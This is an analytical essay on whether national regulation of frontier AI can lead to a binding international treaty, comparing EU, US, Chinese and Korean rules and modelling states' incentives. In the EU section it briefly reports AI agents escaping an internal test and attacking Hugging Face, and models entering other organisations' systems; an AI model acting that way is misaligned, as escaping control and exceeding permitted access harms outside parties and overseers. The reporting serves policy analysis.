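# From national AI regulation to a binding international treaty on advanced AI

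## The argument that national regulation can lead to a treaty

Advanced AI, often called frontier AI, means the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their time and their expected successors. A few companies, mostly in the United States and China, build these systems. Almost all the rules they face are national regulation. Here that term covers law that a state makes and enforces, as well as law from part of a state, such as California, or from the European Union on behalf of its members. No worldwide treaty limits what anyone may build. The closest is the Council of Europe's 2024 framework convention on AI and human rights, which sets general duties and leaves most of the detail to the countries that join.

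The researchers, campaigners and former politicians who want a binding treaty on advanced AI disagree about how to get one. Some expect a regulate-first path, in which states regulate at home, their rules and interests converge, and a treaty eventually becomes possible. Others want a treaty-first path, in which states agree internationally before strong national regulation exists, or at least without waiting for it. Other people want no treaty.

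### How a state takes on a treaty's obligations

The 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties defines a treaty as a written agreement between states under international law, whatever its title, so a document called a "convention", "protocol" or "accord" may or may not be one. Soft law consists of declarations, codes and standards that states or companies accept without legal obligation. A government that drops a soft-law promise may damage its reputation, but it does not breach a treaty. In *International law and advanced AI* (2024), an essay for the Institute for Law & AI, James Baker classed most international work on AI up to then as soft law.

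A government usually joins a treaty in two steps, signature and ratification. By signing, it signals that it supports the text and means to consider joining. It must then not undermine the treaty's purpose, but it does not yet have to carry out the duties in the text. By ratifying, it consents to those duties, and many constitutions require a vote in parliament first. Even after a government ratifies, the treaty binds nobody until it enters into force, and the text normally sets a condition for that, such as a minimum number of ratifications. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, for example, opened for signature in 1996 but has never entered into force, because 44 listed states must all ratify it and several have not.

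Treaties bind states, but companies build most advanced AI. Baker points out that a treaty would therefore need a legal way to reach private developers. Treaties usually do this by requiring each party to pass domestic law, and even if a treaty addressed companies directly, states would still do most of the enforcing. A treaty would therefore have to work partly through national regulation. The dispute is over which comes first and whether one helps to produce the other.

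### Why advanced AI may need rules across borders

A state with strict AI law can still suffer harm from a model that a company trained in another country. Baker thinks damage from misuse or malfunction is unlikely to stay inside the few countries where developers work. Trained models are also software, so anyone who steals or downloads one can copy it again.

Competition between countries adds to the difficulty. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024), Haydn Belfield describes a possible "compute haven", a country that, like a tax haven, would attract developers by imposing few requirements on them and so undercut other countries' security, regulation and industry. PauseAI, a campaign group, goes further and expects no country to halt AI training for long while its rivals continue.

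In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Dean Ball accepts that the risks are serious but doubts that a worldwide regime can work. He thinks each country has a right to decide how it uses such a general technology, short of truly catastrophic harm. He does not see how anyone could enforce even that limit without a global system for monitoring how people use AI.

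### The five steps

Set out in full, the regulate-first argument runs like this:

1. Companies or states build powerful systems, and people see the harm that those systems do or nearly do. Until then the risk is a forecast, and legislators find forecasts easy to postpone.
2. States regulate at home, for domestic reasons: to protect their own citizens, infrastructure and secrets. They need no foreign partner for this.
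3. The national rules grow alike. Regulators borrow from one another, and companies that sell in many countries press for one set of tests instead of a dozen.
4. Regulated states gain both a reason to bind others and the means to do it. The reason is the level playing field, a situation in which competitors in different countries bear the same regulatory costs. The means include trained inspectors, records of who is training what, and control over things that outsiders want, such as a large market or advanced chips.
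5. A treaty records the rules that the leading states already share and extends them to states that lack them.

Much of this route's appeal is that governments have to do little early on, and none has to trust a rival until near the end. But each step depends on the one before, so a failure at any point would stop the process. If each of the five steps had an 80% chance of following from the previous one (an invented figure, for illustration), the chance of completing all five would be about one in three.

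People often confuse three claims about what national regulation does for a treaty. The likelihood claim is that once the main AI states regulate, a treaty will probably follow. The readiness claim is more modest. It holds that national regulation does not bring about a treaty, but that states with regulation can move quickly if a treaty becomes politically possible. The necessity claim is that no treaty is possible without national regulation. Evidence for one claim may not support the others. For example, a single treaty that states concluded without any national law behind it would refute the necessity claim but not the other two.

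### Whether a treaty becomes likely

*The Hopium Wars* (2024), by the MIT physicist Max Tegmark, states the likelihood claim most clearly. The essay argues against a strategy that Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, calls the "entente", in which a coalition of democracies builds powerful AI quickly, keeps chips from its adversaries, and uses its lead to offer everyone else a bargain they are better off taking. Tegmark calls this a suicide race. He argues that the winner of an arms race ends up better off than the loser, but that both sides lose if either one builds artificial general intelligence (AGI, a system that can do essentially all cognitive tasks at least as well as a human) before anyone knows how to control it.

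Under his alternative, the United States and China would first each adopt safety standards for AI, as they have for medicines and aircraft, purely out of self-interest. AI tools that met the standards could be sold, but AGI could be sold only after its developer gave a quantitative safety guarantee of the kind that regulators require for a jet engine or a nuclear reactor. For potentially uncontrollable systems, the standards would cover development as well as sale. Once both countries had separately adopted standards, they would have reason to cooperate, because harmonised standards would make exports easier and joint pressure on other countries would stop companies from moving to places with weak or corrupt governments.

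This is close to the five-step chain, with two differences. Tegmark predicts international coordination, which could be much weaker than a treaty. He also wants the standards in place before anyone builds AGI, so regulators could not wait for the most powerful systems to show the harm they do.

Tegmark's evidence is an analogy with aviation and drug regulation. Aviation does rest on a treaty, the Chicago Convention of 1944, but drug regulators have harmonised mostly through technical guidelines that bind no one until national authorities adopt them. More fundamentally, a country that keeps a dangerous drug off its market does not become weaker than its neighbours, whereas a country that holds back AGI might, if AGI turns out to be controllable. Tegmark replies that AGI will not be controllable in time, so restraint benefits a country whatever others do. The argument therefore depends heavily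 on whether governments believe him about loss of control. A government that believes him has a reason to restrain its own companies and will strongly want its rivals restrained too, but one that does not will see the same national standard as an advantage for its rivals.

Belfield gives more of the machinery. He begins with domestic laws that apply once a developer trains a model with more than a set amount of computing power, and he treats about 10²⁶ arithmetic operations as the emerging threshold. Duties would tighten by stages. Notice of a large training run would grow into a risk assessment and perhaps into prior approval, while reports on data centres would grow into audits. Beside this domestic layer he puts three international institutions:

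- An International AI Agency would set common safeguards, monitor compliance and share benefits, on the model of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). It would grow out of the government AI safety institutes that already test models, and out of the AI summits.
- A Secure Chips Agreement would work like the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Its parties would export large quantities of the most advanced AI chips only to states whose regulation the agency had found compliant.
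- A partnership between the United States, its allies and companies would carry out the largest training runs.

The chip agreement turns similar national rules into pressure on outsiders. Belfield argues that it needs only a few active members, because the key firms are in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. Chips also go out of date within months or a few years, so a country that is refused them cannot rely on a stockpile. He expects the whole process to take years or decades, with each stage creating pressure to close loopholes and stop free-riding.

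Later events count against that last expectation. Belfield's starting point in September 2024 included an American executive order on AI, which President Trump rescinded four months later, so the steps can be reversed. The convergence was also looser than he suggested, since the EU's AI Act sets its main computing threshold at 10²⁵ operations, ten times lower than the American order's. And his nuclear precedent does not quite show national regulation coming first. By his own account, states founded the IAEA in 1957, when the first full-scale power plants were being built and the details of domestic safety regimes were still being worked out. The national and international rules developed together, and the agency's model agreement on inspections took another thirteen years.

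Ball and Belfield disagree about how long control over chips will provide leverage. Belfield says China is years if not decades away from a home-grown supply. Ball argues that export controls have made China invest more in its own chips, that an alternative supply is inevitable, and that chips will be no use as a tool of foreign policy once it exists. Both could be right about the facts. The regulate-first path would then have a problem, because its institutions take decades to build and the leverage behind them might not last that long. Belfield also thinks an agency of American allies without China is more likely than one that includes it. Such an agency could still produce a binding treaty, but the treaty would leave out one of the two leading AI powers.

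### Rules that wait for an opening

Ball offers the best example of the readiness claim, even though he dismisses the prospect of a global regime for now. He wants the United States to put its effort into domestic governance that other countries could adopt if they came to want it. He writes that there may be "narrow windows of opportunity" for cooperation later, and that the United States is most likely to seize them if it already has governance practices that demonstrably work.

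Ball distrusts a central government regulator, which he thinks special interests would lobby and Congress would underfund. He would instead have a public commission license several competing private bodies, which would set standards and audit AI developers who opted in. Certified developers would be protected from lawsuits over harm that their customers cause by misusing their models. Ball expects private bodies to work across borders more easily than governments do, which may well help standards spread. The scheme is less obviously a basis for a treaty, because foreign governments would want to know what the state itself had promised, and under an opt-in scheme the state would promise little about developers who stay out.

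Baker judged in 2024 that binding rules were unlikely soon, but that a sudden jump in capabilities, a shift in world politics or a serious AI incident could change minds fast. Readiness could then matter a great deal, because the IAEA's statute took more than ten years from the first UN discussions, and Baker doubts that states will have that long with AI. Existing law would give negotiators something to work from. He suggests the EU's AI Act as a model for rules on particular uses, and American export controls as a base for a wider agreement on chips.

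OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) makes a similar argument. It calls for "reverse federalism", in which Congress copies the common elements of recent laws in California, New York and Illinois. Democracies would then develop compatible safety frameworks, and their AI safety institutes would develop shared methods that governments could one day use to check whether others are applying agreed safeguards. OpenAI has an interest in this plan, which would override state laws on these risks and let federal evaluators recommend changes to a model but not block its release. The point about shared methods still holds, because governments that have never tested a model at home will struggle to judge someone else's tests.

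### Whether a treaty could come without it

Belfield, Ball and Tegmark can all make their case without claiming that national regulation must come before a treaty, and that claim looks false as a matter of law. States can sign a treaty first and legislate afterwards, and treaties often require them to do so. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) describes a draft treaty of this kind from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American research group. Its first article would forbid states to develop artificial superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) or to let anyone in their jurisdiction work towards it, so national prohibitions would follow from the treaty.

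*A Narrow Path* (2024), a plan from the campaign group ControlAI, is harder to classify. In its first phase, countries would immediately adopt laws and set up institutions to prevent anyone from building superintelligence for twenty years. International institutions would follow in the next phase. Tegmark cites the plan as a model for coordination that follows national standards, and the order does match, but the reasoning is different. In the plan, the international institutions are meant to keep controls on AI from collapsing under rivalry between states or rogue development. National rules come first but need international support to survive, which is close to what treaty-first advocates say.

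A weaker version of the necessity claim, that states might conclude a treaty without national regulation but could not make it work, is easier to defend. *New AI safety treaty paper out* summarises a proposal for a network of AI safety institutes that would oversee audits of large models and have authority to pause development. Such institutes need staff, access to models and legal powers. Whether states must put these in place before a treaty or could do so afterwards is a practical question, and the answer may differ from country to country.

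### What each step has to answer

- Will the harm from powerful systems become visible early enough, and clearly enough, for governments to act on it while they still can?
- Will the states that matter most pass rules that actually constrain their leading developers, and keep those rules when governments change?
- Do rules that look alike on paper demand the same things in practice, and do they converge on strict standards or on lenient ones?
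- Will regulated companies and governments try to bind their foreign competitors, or will they find it cheaper to weaken their own rules? If they do try, will their leverage last long enough?
- What would a treaty add to rules that states already share, and would the states outside that circle, or a rival inside it, ratify the text and let others check?

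## National rules on advanced AI and how far they agree

By December 2026 the European Union, China, South Korea and the US states of California, New York and Illinois had passed laws that apply to developers of advanced AI. The US federal government relied almost entirely on voluntary arrangements. Most of the laws require developers to assess their models and write down how they manage risk. The laws differ far more over who may check that work and who may stop a release.

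### The European Union

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, treats general-purpose models separately from the products that companies build on them. Under Article 53, a company that offers such a model in the EU must keep technical documentation, inform the businesses that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Stricter duties apply to models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes this risk when training used more than 10²⁵ operations, and the European Commission, the EU's executive, can also designate smaller models. Under Article 55, the developer must evaluate the model, partly by attacking it to find weaknesses, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

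A voluntary code of practice details the Act's requirements and gives companies that sign it an accepted way to show that they comply. Signatories agree to use independent evaluators unless the model closely resembles one already shown to be safe or they cannot find anyone qualified. They also accept deadlines for a first incident report, ranging from two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure to fifteen for serious harm to health or property. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports an interview in which Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, described outside testing as an obligation under the Act itself. Article 55 requires evaluation but does not clearly require outside evaluators, so the code contains the firmer commitment to outside testing.

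The duties took effect in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026) lists its main powers, which are to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers do not need the Commission's approval before a release.

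The Commission's AI Office, which supervises these models, sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Earlier, in July, OpenAI agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves) escaped from an internal test and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. Anthropic then reviewed more than 140,000 of its own test runs and found three incidents in which its models had entered other organisations' systems, according to Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack*.

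The Commission asked both companies for information, and lawyers disputed whether the Act applied, as Constantin (2026) reported in *'AI must remain under human direction'*. The Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, but not tests in real-world conditions. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* quotes a Commission official who said the rules would not apply during testing but would apply once a model escaped and affected the EU market. No court has ruled on that reading. As of October, the Commission had not found a breach or imposed a penalty.

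On 6 November it sent the two companies further questions. Virkkunen told journalists that the companies had been reporting incidents, but that the Commission still had no overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. ECO reports that she also said companies sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing. A legal duty to report incidents is of limited use if the developer does not notice them.

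While the Commission was gaining these powers, the EU postponed other parts of the Act. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, entered into force on 27 July 2026. It delays the duties for "high-risk" uses, such as hiring, by 16 months to December 2027, and those for AI inside regulated products by 12 months to August 2028, according to the reference page *Digital Omnibus on AI*. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* adds that the law eases requirements for certain categories of business. It rolled back nothing already in force, so the duties on general-purpose models remain. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes that it also enlarged the AI Office's enforcement role. The law also banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. That ban has been in force since 2 December, and breaches can cost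 a company up to 7% of worldwide turnover, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026).

### The American states

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers who have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. Its heavier duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish and follow a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk, which is roughly the risk that a single incident kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does $1 billion of damage. They must also publish a report on each new model when they release it, and regularly send the state summaries of the risks from models they use only in-house.

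A California law requires developers to report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million in penalties for each violation. The law leaves each developer to decide how much risk is acceptable, and it gives no official the power to block a release.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, now closely follows California's law. It has the same computing and revenue thresholds, but a shorter reporting deadline of 72 hours and penalties of up to $3 million for repeat violations. The bill the legislature passed in June 2025 would also have forbidden developers to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the governor's amendments removed that ban.

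All three states require transparency and incident reporting, and Illinois's SB 315 also requires safety audits. California's governor then signed SB 813 and AB 1405 in autumn 2026. The two laws set up a state process for validating AI auditors, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). SB 813 began in 2025 as a proposal close to Ball's scheme of licensed private bodies.

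Other states have retreated. Colorado replaced its 2024 AI Act in May 2026 with a law that relies mainly on notices. Utah's HB 286, which used California's thresholds and 15-day deadline, cleared a House committee without dissent but died in the state senate after the White House said it was "categorically opposed", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Its Republican sponsor, Doug Fiefia, plans to bring it back, according to Keith's *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (2026).

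### The US federal government

President Trump signed an executive order on 2 June 2026 that set up voluntary federal review of models before release. According to Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), agencies led by the National Security Agency (NSA), an intelligence agency, design classified tests of models' ability to carry out cyberattacks. The NSA's director decides which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to these models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The order's section on this review explicitly does not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

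A May draft allowed up to 90 days of access, while some industry officials wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). In August the administration met the leading companies and settled on a voluntary framework but kept its text private, according to Nolan's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026). Because the tests and the agreement on how to use them are both secret, another government can't easily judge whether its own tests are equivalent.

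Ten days after the order, the government showed that it could still interrupt a release. On 12 June the Commerce Department told Anthropic that any foreign person would need a licence to use its new models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic disabled both for every customer. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* ties the decision to a possible way to bypass the safeguards on cybersecurity tasks, which Anthropic called a narrow issue. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reported that the department withdrew the controls within weeks, after a review with the company. According to S&P Global (2026), the official who runs the export-control bureau told Congress that other agencies had not reviewed the decision and that the law did not require them to.

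On 29 September Trump and the heads or senior executives of Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company promises internal controls, a team to check them, an independent external auditor and a board committee to oversee both. Crowell & Moring note that the text says only that it may make sense "over time" to turn these steps into law. El Cronista's *What is Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force'?* found nothing that gave the new federal task force a role in enforcing the pledge. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies agreed on 3 December to hire the auditors by the end of the month and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027.

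Congress has passed no law on frontier developers and has not preempted, or displaced, state law. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. The administration has since tried an executive order, a legislative framework and a proposed agency statement, none of which is a statute, as Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) points out.

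The leading bill is the FRONTIER Act, introduced in the House in July 2026 with sponsors from both parties. It covers developers above 10²⁶ operations and would require model documentation, risk plans, independent audits and incident reports, with duties that depend on the developer's size, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). As introduced, it would have barred states from adding their own requirements on risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. On 19 November its Democratic co-author, Lori Trahan, published an outline that would preserve stricter state laws, as Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports. Her Republican co-author had not agreed to the changes.

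The November elections improved the odds for her version, but perhaps not by enough. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Most bills need 60 votes to get through the Senate. Trump has ruled out federal AI regulation, and overriding a veto takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if everyone votes. The bill will also lapse when the new Congress meets in January, so its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

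### China

China regulates AI mainly through the services that companies offer to the public. The Interim Measures for generative AI, in force since August 2023, do not apply to organisations that develop or use a model without offering it to the public in mainland China. If a public service could influence opinion or mobilise people, the provider must carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. In practice, providers wait for the regulator to accept the filing before they launch, so the system works much like licensing. The regulator had accepted several hundred services by late 2025.

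In China, a national standard sets out what the provider must test. The provider keeps a bank of at least 2,000 questions covering 31 kinds of risk and samples at least 1,000 of them. At least 90% of the model's answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a second set of at least 500 questions that it should decline, and no more than 5% of a third set of harmless questions. The 31 risks are mostly about content: political offences, discrimination, commercial wrongdoing and violations of personal rights. A model could therefore pass even if it were very capable of helping with a cyberattack. Chinese authorities discuss such dangers, including loss of human control, in their AI Safety Governance Framework, which is not legally binding.

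Since September 2025 providers have also had to label AI-generated content, with a mark that people can see or hear and another in the file's metadata. Rules on services that imitate a human personality followed in July 2026. The draft published in December 2025 would have made providers remind users that they were dealing with AI and step in when a user showed signs of dependence or self-harm. It would also have required a security assessment once a service had a million registered users or 100,000 monthly users. These rules address a real harm, but they have little to do with the dangers that most treaty proposals are meant to prevent.

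### South Korea, Japan and the United Kingdom

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect in January 2026. Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations must assess and reduce risks throughout a model's life, set up a system for handling safety incidents, and send the results to the government. The maximum fine is 30 million won, about $20,000, and the government promised to wait at least a year before imposing any.

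Japan's AI Promotion Act of 2025 has no penalties. The government can investigate harmful uses and give advice, and companies have a general duty to cooperate. The United Kingdom has no statute aimed at frontier developers. Its AI Security Institute tests leading models by agreement with their developers. As a result, Britain has more expertise in testing than several countries with stricter laws, but it has little power to act on the results.

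### The rules side by side

| | EU | California, New York, Illinois | US federal government | China | South Korea | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models or firms covered | General-purpose models on the EU market; strictest duties above 10²⁵ operations | In California and New York, developers above 10²⁶; heaviest duties above $500 million revenue | Companies that volunteer | Services open to the public | Models above 10²⁶ | Partly in substance |
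| Testing before release | Developer must evaluate | Developer must publish its approach and results | Voluntary access for up to 30 days | Security assessment and filing | Developer must assess risks | Mostly in wording |
| Incident reporting | To the AI Office; 2 to 15 days under the code | 15 days in California, 72 hours in New York | No general duty | Under general cybersecurity and content rules | Developer must have a system for handling incidents | In substance on the duty; in wording on what counts |
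| Outside audit | Outside evaluators under the code | Required in Illinois; California will validate auditors | Promised in the Accord | No general duty for frontier models | No general duty | Growing, mostly voluntary |
| Power to stop a release | Commission can restrict or withdraw a model | None in California or New York | Export controls, used once | Regulator can withhold filing or suspend a service | Ministry can order a violation to stop | Far apart |
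| Penalties | 3% of turnover or €15 million | Up to $1 million in California, $3 million in New York | None under the Accord | Suspension; fines under other laws | 30 million won | Far apart |
| Military use | Exempt | Beyond the states' reach | No limit in the order or Accord | Outside rules on public services | Exempt | In substance |

The computing threshold looks like the easiest thing to share. California, New York, South Korea and the FRONTIER Act all use 10²⁶, and the EU's lower figure takes in everything above it. But the number of operations is an imperfect guide to what a model can do. A common approximation is

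training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

where parameters are the model's adjustable numbers and tokens are the fragments of text it trains on. DeepSeek-V3, a leading Chinese model of December 2024, used about 37 billion parameters for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. That gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a third of the EU threshold and a thirtieth of California's. Later Chinese models may well be above both lines, but a treaty with a fixed threshold of 10²⁶ would have missed one of the strongest Chinese systems of its day.

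Another gap is internal use. The EU regulates models on the market and China regulates public services, so their rules are hard to apply to a model that a company is still testing. California's law applies from the start of training and covers in-house use, at least on paper. July's escape happened during an internal test, so this gap matters more than it did when the EU and China wrote their rules.

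The rules differ most on testing, although they describe it in similar words. A Chinese provider mainly shows that a model will not produce forbidden content. A Californian developer chooses its own methods of looking for catastrophic risks and explains them, while the NSA measures cyber capability in secret. Authorities in one system would learn little from another's results.

The EU and the American states agree that a developer must promptly report incidents to a public authority, but they disagree about which incidents it must report. Under California's SB 53, loss of control over a model is a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. An escape that injures nobody could still qualify if the model deceived its developer in a way that showed a materially higher catastrophic risk, but a break-in at another company would not automatically count. Under the EU code,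 a serious cybersecurity breach does count and must be reported within five days, so a developer could have to report an event in the EU but not in California.

Outside auditing has advanced the most during 2026, through Illinois's law, California's validation scheme and the Accord. There is no common standard yet for what an auditor must examine, and under the Accord each company hires its own auditor. If the auditors settle on one method, states could adopt it with little effort.

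The jurisdictions differ most in their power to stop a release. China can block a product before its public release, while the EU can intervene under stated legal conditions. The US federal government has shown it can act faster than either, but it used a law written for other purposes and withdrew the order within weeks. Maximum penalties also vary widely. The EU can fine a company with worldwide turnover of €20 billion up to €600 million. California's maximum is $1 million per violation, about half an hour of that company's turnover.

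Governments agree most completely on leaving military use out of their AI rules. American policy has gone further and discouraged companies from setting their own limits. The Pentagon labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company resisted demands to loosen its safeguards on military use, according to the Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government*.

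Much of the weakening since 2025, including the EU's delays and Colorado's new law, has affected rules on everyday uses of AI, such as decisions about jobs and credit. Over the same period, legal duties on frontier developers grew in Europe and three American states. The main exception is that New York abandoned a ban, the one provision that would have made a developer hold back a dangerous model.

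### Measuring similarity

The best-known attempt to measure agreement, *The global landscape of AI ethics guidelines* (2019), covers principles rather than laws. Anna Jobin, Marcello Ienca and Effy Vayena collected 84 documents from governments, companies and other bodies and recorded which ethical principles each contained. Transparency appeared in 73, justice or fairness in 68, and responsibility in 60. No principle appeared in all 84, and the documents differed widely on what the shared principles meant and how to carry them out.

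A similar count of legal duties would have the same problem. Of the five sets of rules in the table, four impose a legal duty to assess risk, three to report incidents to an authority, and one to undergo an outside audit. The four risk-assessment duties are less alike than the count suggests, since they include both a Chinese content test and a Californian assessment of catastrophic risk. A better measure would compare what each law required the developer to do about the same model or incident. The July escape is a natural test case, though the EU's lawyers do not yet agree on what EU law required.

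### What a treaty could copy

A treaty that recorded only what these rules already share would be short. Each party would require developers above an agreed threshold to assess severe risks, keep a written safety plan and report serious incidents to a national authority, which could then warn its counterparts abroad. Negotiators could copy the safety plan requirement almost word for word from California's law or the EU's code. The obvious first threshold is 10²⁶ operations, with a procedure for adding capable models that fall below it. Negotiators would need to write a new common definition of an incident, ideally one that includes model escapes that injure nobody.

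The rules on labelling AI-generated content are at least as similar. China has required labels since 2025, and the EU's transparency duties have applied since August 2026, according to Cobalt's *Digital Omnibus on AI*. California also has a watermarking law. An agreement on labels would be easy to reach but would do almost nothing to reduce catastrophic risk.

Although the short treaty contains only existing national rules, it would still require considerable changes from China and the United States, the two countries that build most advanced AI. China would have to extend its rules from public services to the training and internal use of models. The United States would need a federal statute that Congress has not passed and the president opposes. The EU would have to do very little that is new, and California almost nothing.

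A treaty based on the shared national rules would also carry over their omissions. Those rules set no common limit on what anyone may build and include no agreed power to stop a release. They also leave out military use, as the Council of Europe's convention does for national defence. If the treaty copied that exemption, a government could lawfully run its most dangerous project as a military one.

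## Why regulated companies and governments may seek a common rule

Although overlapping national rules give negotiators provisions to put in a treaty, governments still need a reason to start negotiating. Supporters of regulating nationally first usually say that reason is the desire for a level playing field. When a state passes a rule that slows its own companies or raises their costs, foreign rivals that don't face the rule can move faster or charge less. The companies can ask their government to repeal the rule or to get other countries to adopt it too. If repeal looks hopeless, it makes more sense to lobby for wider adoption, and companies that fought the rule at home may end up on the same side as the campaigners who wanted it.

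How hard companies and governments push for a common rule depends on what the national rule covers. A product safety standard usually applies to imports too, so local and foreign firms bear the same cost in the home market. A rule about how a company behaves, or what it may build, applies to the home company wherever it sells but not to its foreign rivals. Most of the EU's duties on AI models work like a product standard, because they apply to anyone who offers a model in the EU. A limit on training, which many treaty proposals contain, would bind only home companies until other countries adopted it. The pressure for a common rule should therefore be greatest for limits on training, which no large state has yet passed.

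### How the United States exported its environmental rules

The political scientist Elizabeth DeSombre (2000) examined American attempts to spread domestic environmental rules abroad in *Domestic Sources of International Environmental Policy*. She found that a successful attempt needed a coalition of environmental groups, which wanted the protection, and regulated companies, which feared that unregulated foreign firms would undercut them. The United States also had to make a credible threat to restrict imports of goods for which it was the other country's main customer. The coalition helped make the threat credible, since Congress is more likely to carry out a threat when a domestic industry wants it to.

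Shrimp fishing shows how this can work. American shrimpers bitterly opposed a 1987 rule requiring devices in their nets that let sea turtles escape. In 1989 Congress banned shrimp imports from countries without comparable protection for turtles. This helped both the turtles and the American shrimpers, whose foreign competitors now faced a similar cost.

In *Trading Places* (2010), R. Daniel Kelemen and David Vogel used similar reasoning to explain why the United States and the EU swapped roles on environmental treaties. In the 1970s and 1980s the United States had some of the world's strictest environmental laws, and it pressed for treaties holding others to similar standards. A 1969 American law restricted imports of endangered animals and required the government to seek an international conference. Four years later, that conference produced the convention on trade in endangered species.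 The United States was also a leading supporter of the 1987 ozone treaty.

From about 1990, European standards tightened faster than American ones, and the EU became keener on treaties than the United States. The EU joined the Basel Convention on hazardous waste, the Convention on Biological Diversity, the Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases and the Stockholm Convention on long-lived pollutants, all of which the United States signed but never ratified.

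The timing fits the level-playing-field account, but it also fits a simpler explanation based on domestic politics. Two-thirds of the US Senate must approve a treaty, so a minority can block it, while environmental movements gained more influence over elections in Europe. Kelemen and Vogel also give domestic politics a large role. They think it determines how strict national rules are, and that strict rules then give governments an extra reason to want other countries bound too. The evidence for that extra reason is mostly a correlation between strict national rules and support for treaties.

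### A two-country example

Invented numbers can illustrate why a regulated state wants its rival to adopt the same rule and why the rival may refuse. Suppose a safety rule places a burden of 4 on each state that adopts it, and each adoption gives both states a safety benefit of 3. If both adopt the rule, each bears a burden of 4 and receives two benefits of 3, for a net gain of 2.

| | Rival adopts | Rival does not adopt |
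|---|---|---|
| **Home state adopts** | Home 2, rival 2 | Home −1, rival 3 |
| **Home state does not adopt** | Home 3, rival −1 | Home 0, rival 0 |

Adopting the rule leaves a state worse off by 1 whatever the other state does, because it gives up 4 to gain 3. If both states consider only their own results, both will refuse and get 0, although each would get 2 if both adopted the rule. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

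If the home state has regulated anyway, perhaps after an accident, it is stuck at −1. It would move to 2 if its rival joined, a gain of 3, so it wants a common rule. The rival would fall from 3 to 2, so it has no reason to agree unless staying out brings a trade penalty of more than 1 or joining brings a payment of more than 1. The home state could pay up to 3 without ending up worse off.

The home state could also threaten to repeal its rule. The rival would then have to choose between joining, which gives it 2, and a world without rules, which gives it 0. On these numbers the threat is credible, because repeal would also move the home state from −1 to 0. But once the rival has joined, the home state is tempted to drop the rule while the rival keeps it, which would give the home state 3. A treaty therefore has to bind the home state too.

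The dilemma disappears if each state benefits enough from its own rule. If a state's own rule brings it 5 and everything else stays the same, it gains 1 by regulating alone. If this is true of both states, both regulate without a treaty and each ends up with 4. This is roughly what Tegmark hopes will happen with the United States and China, which he expects to restrain AGI out of self-interest.

If only the home state values its own rule at 5, the rival still prefers to stay out. The home state would still gain 3 if the rival joined, but it can no longer use a credible threat of repeal to bargain, because repeal would now lower its payoff from 1 to 0. A government that is completely convinced of the danger will regulate reliably, so its rival can count on it to keep regulating.

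*Global environmental problems*, by the economist Michael Hoel (1991), reaches a related result with a full model of two countries that share a pollutant. If one country cuts its emissions more than its economic interest requires, the other may respond by cutting less. At best, total emissions fall by less than the first country's cut. If the two then negotiate an agreement, the early cut changes what each would get if the talks failed, and total emissions can end up higher than if neither had acted alone. Hoel doubted that an environmental group was wise to push its government into unilateral cuts.

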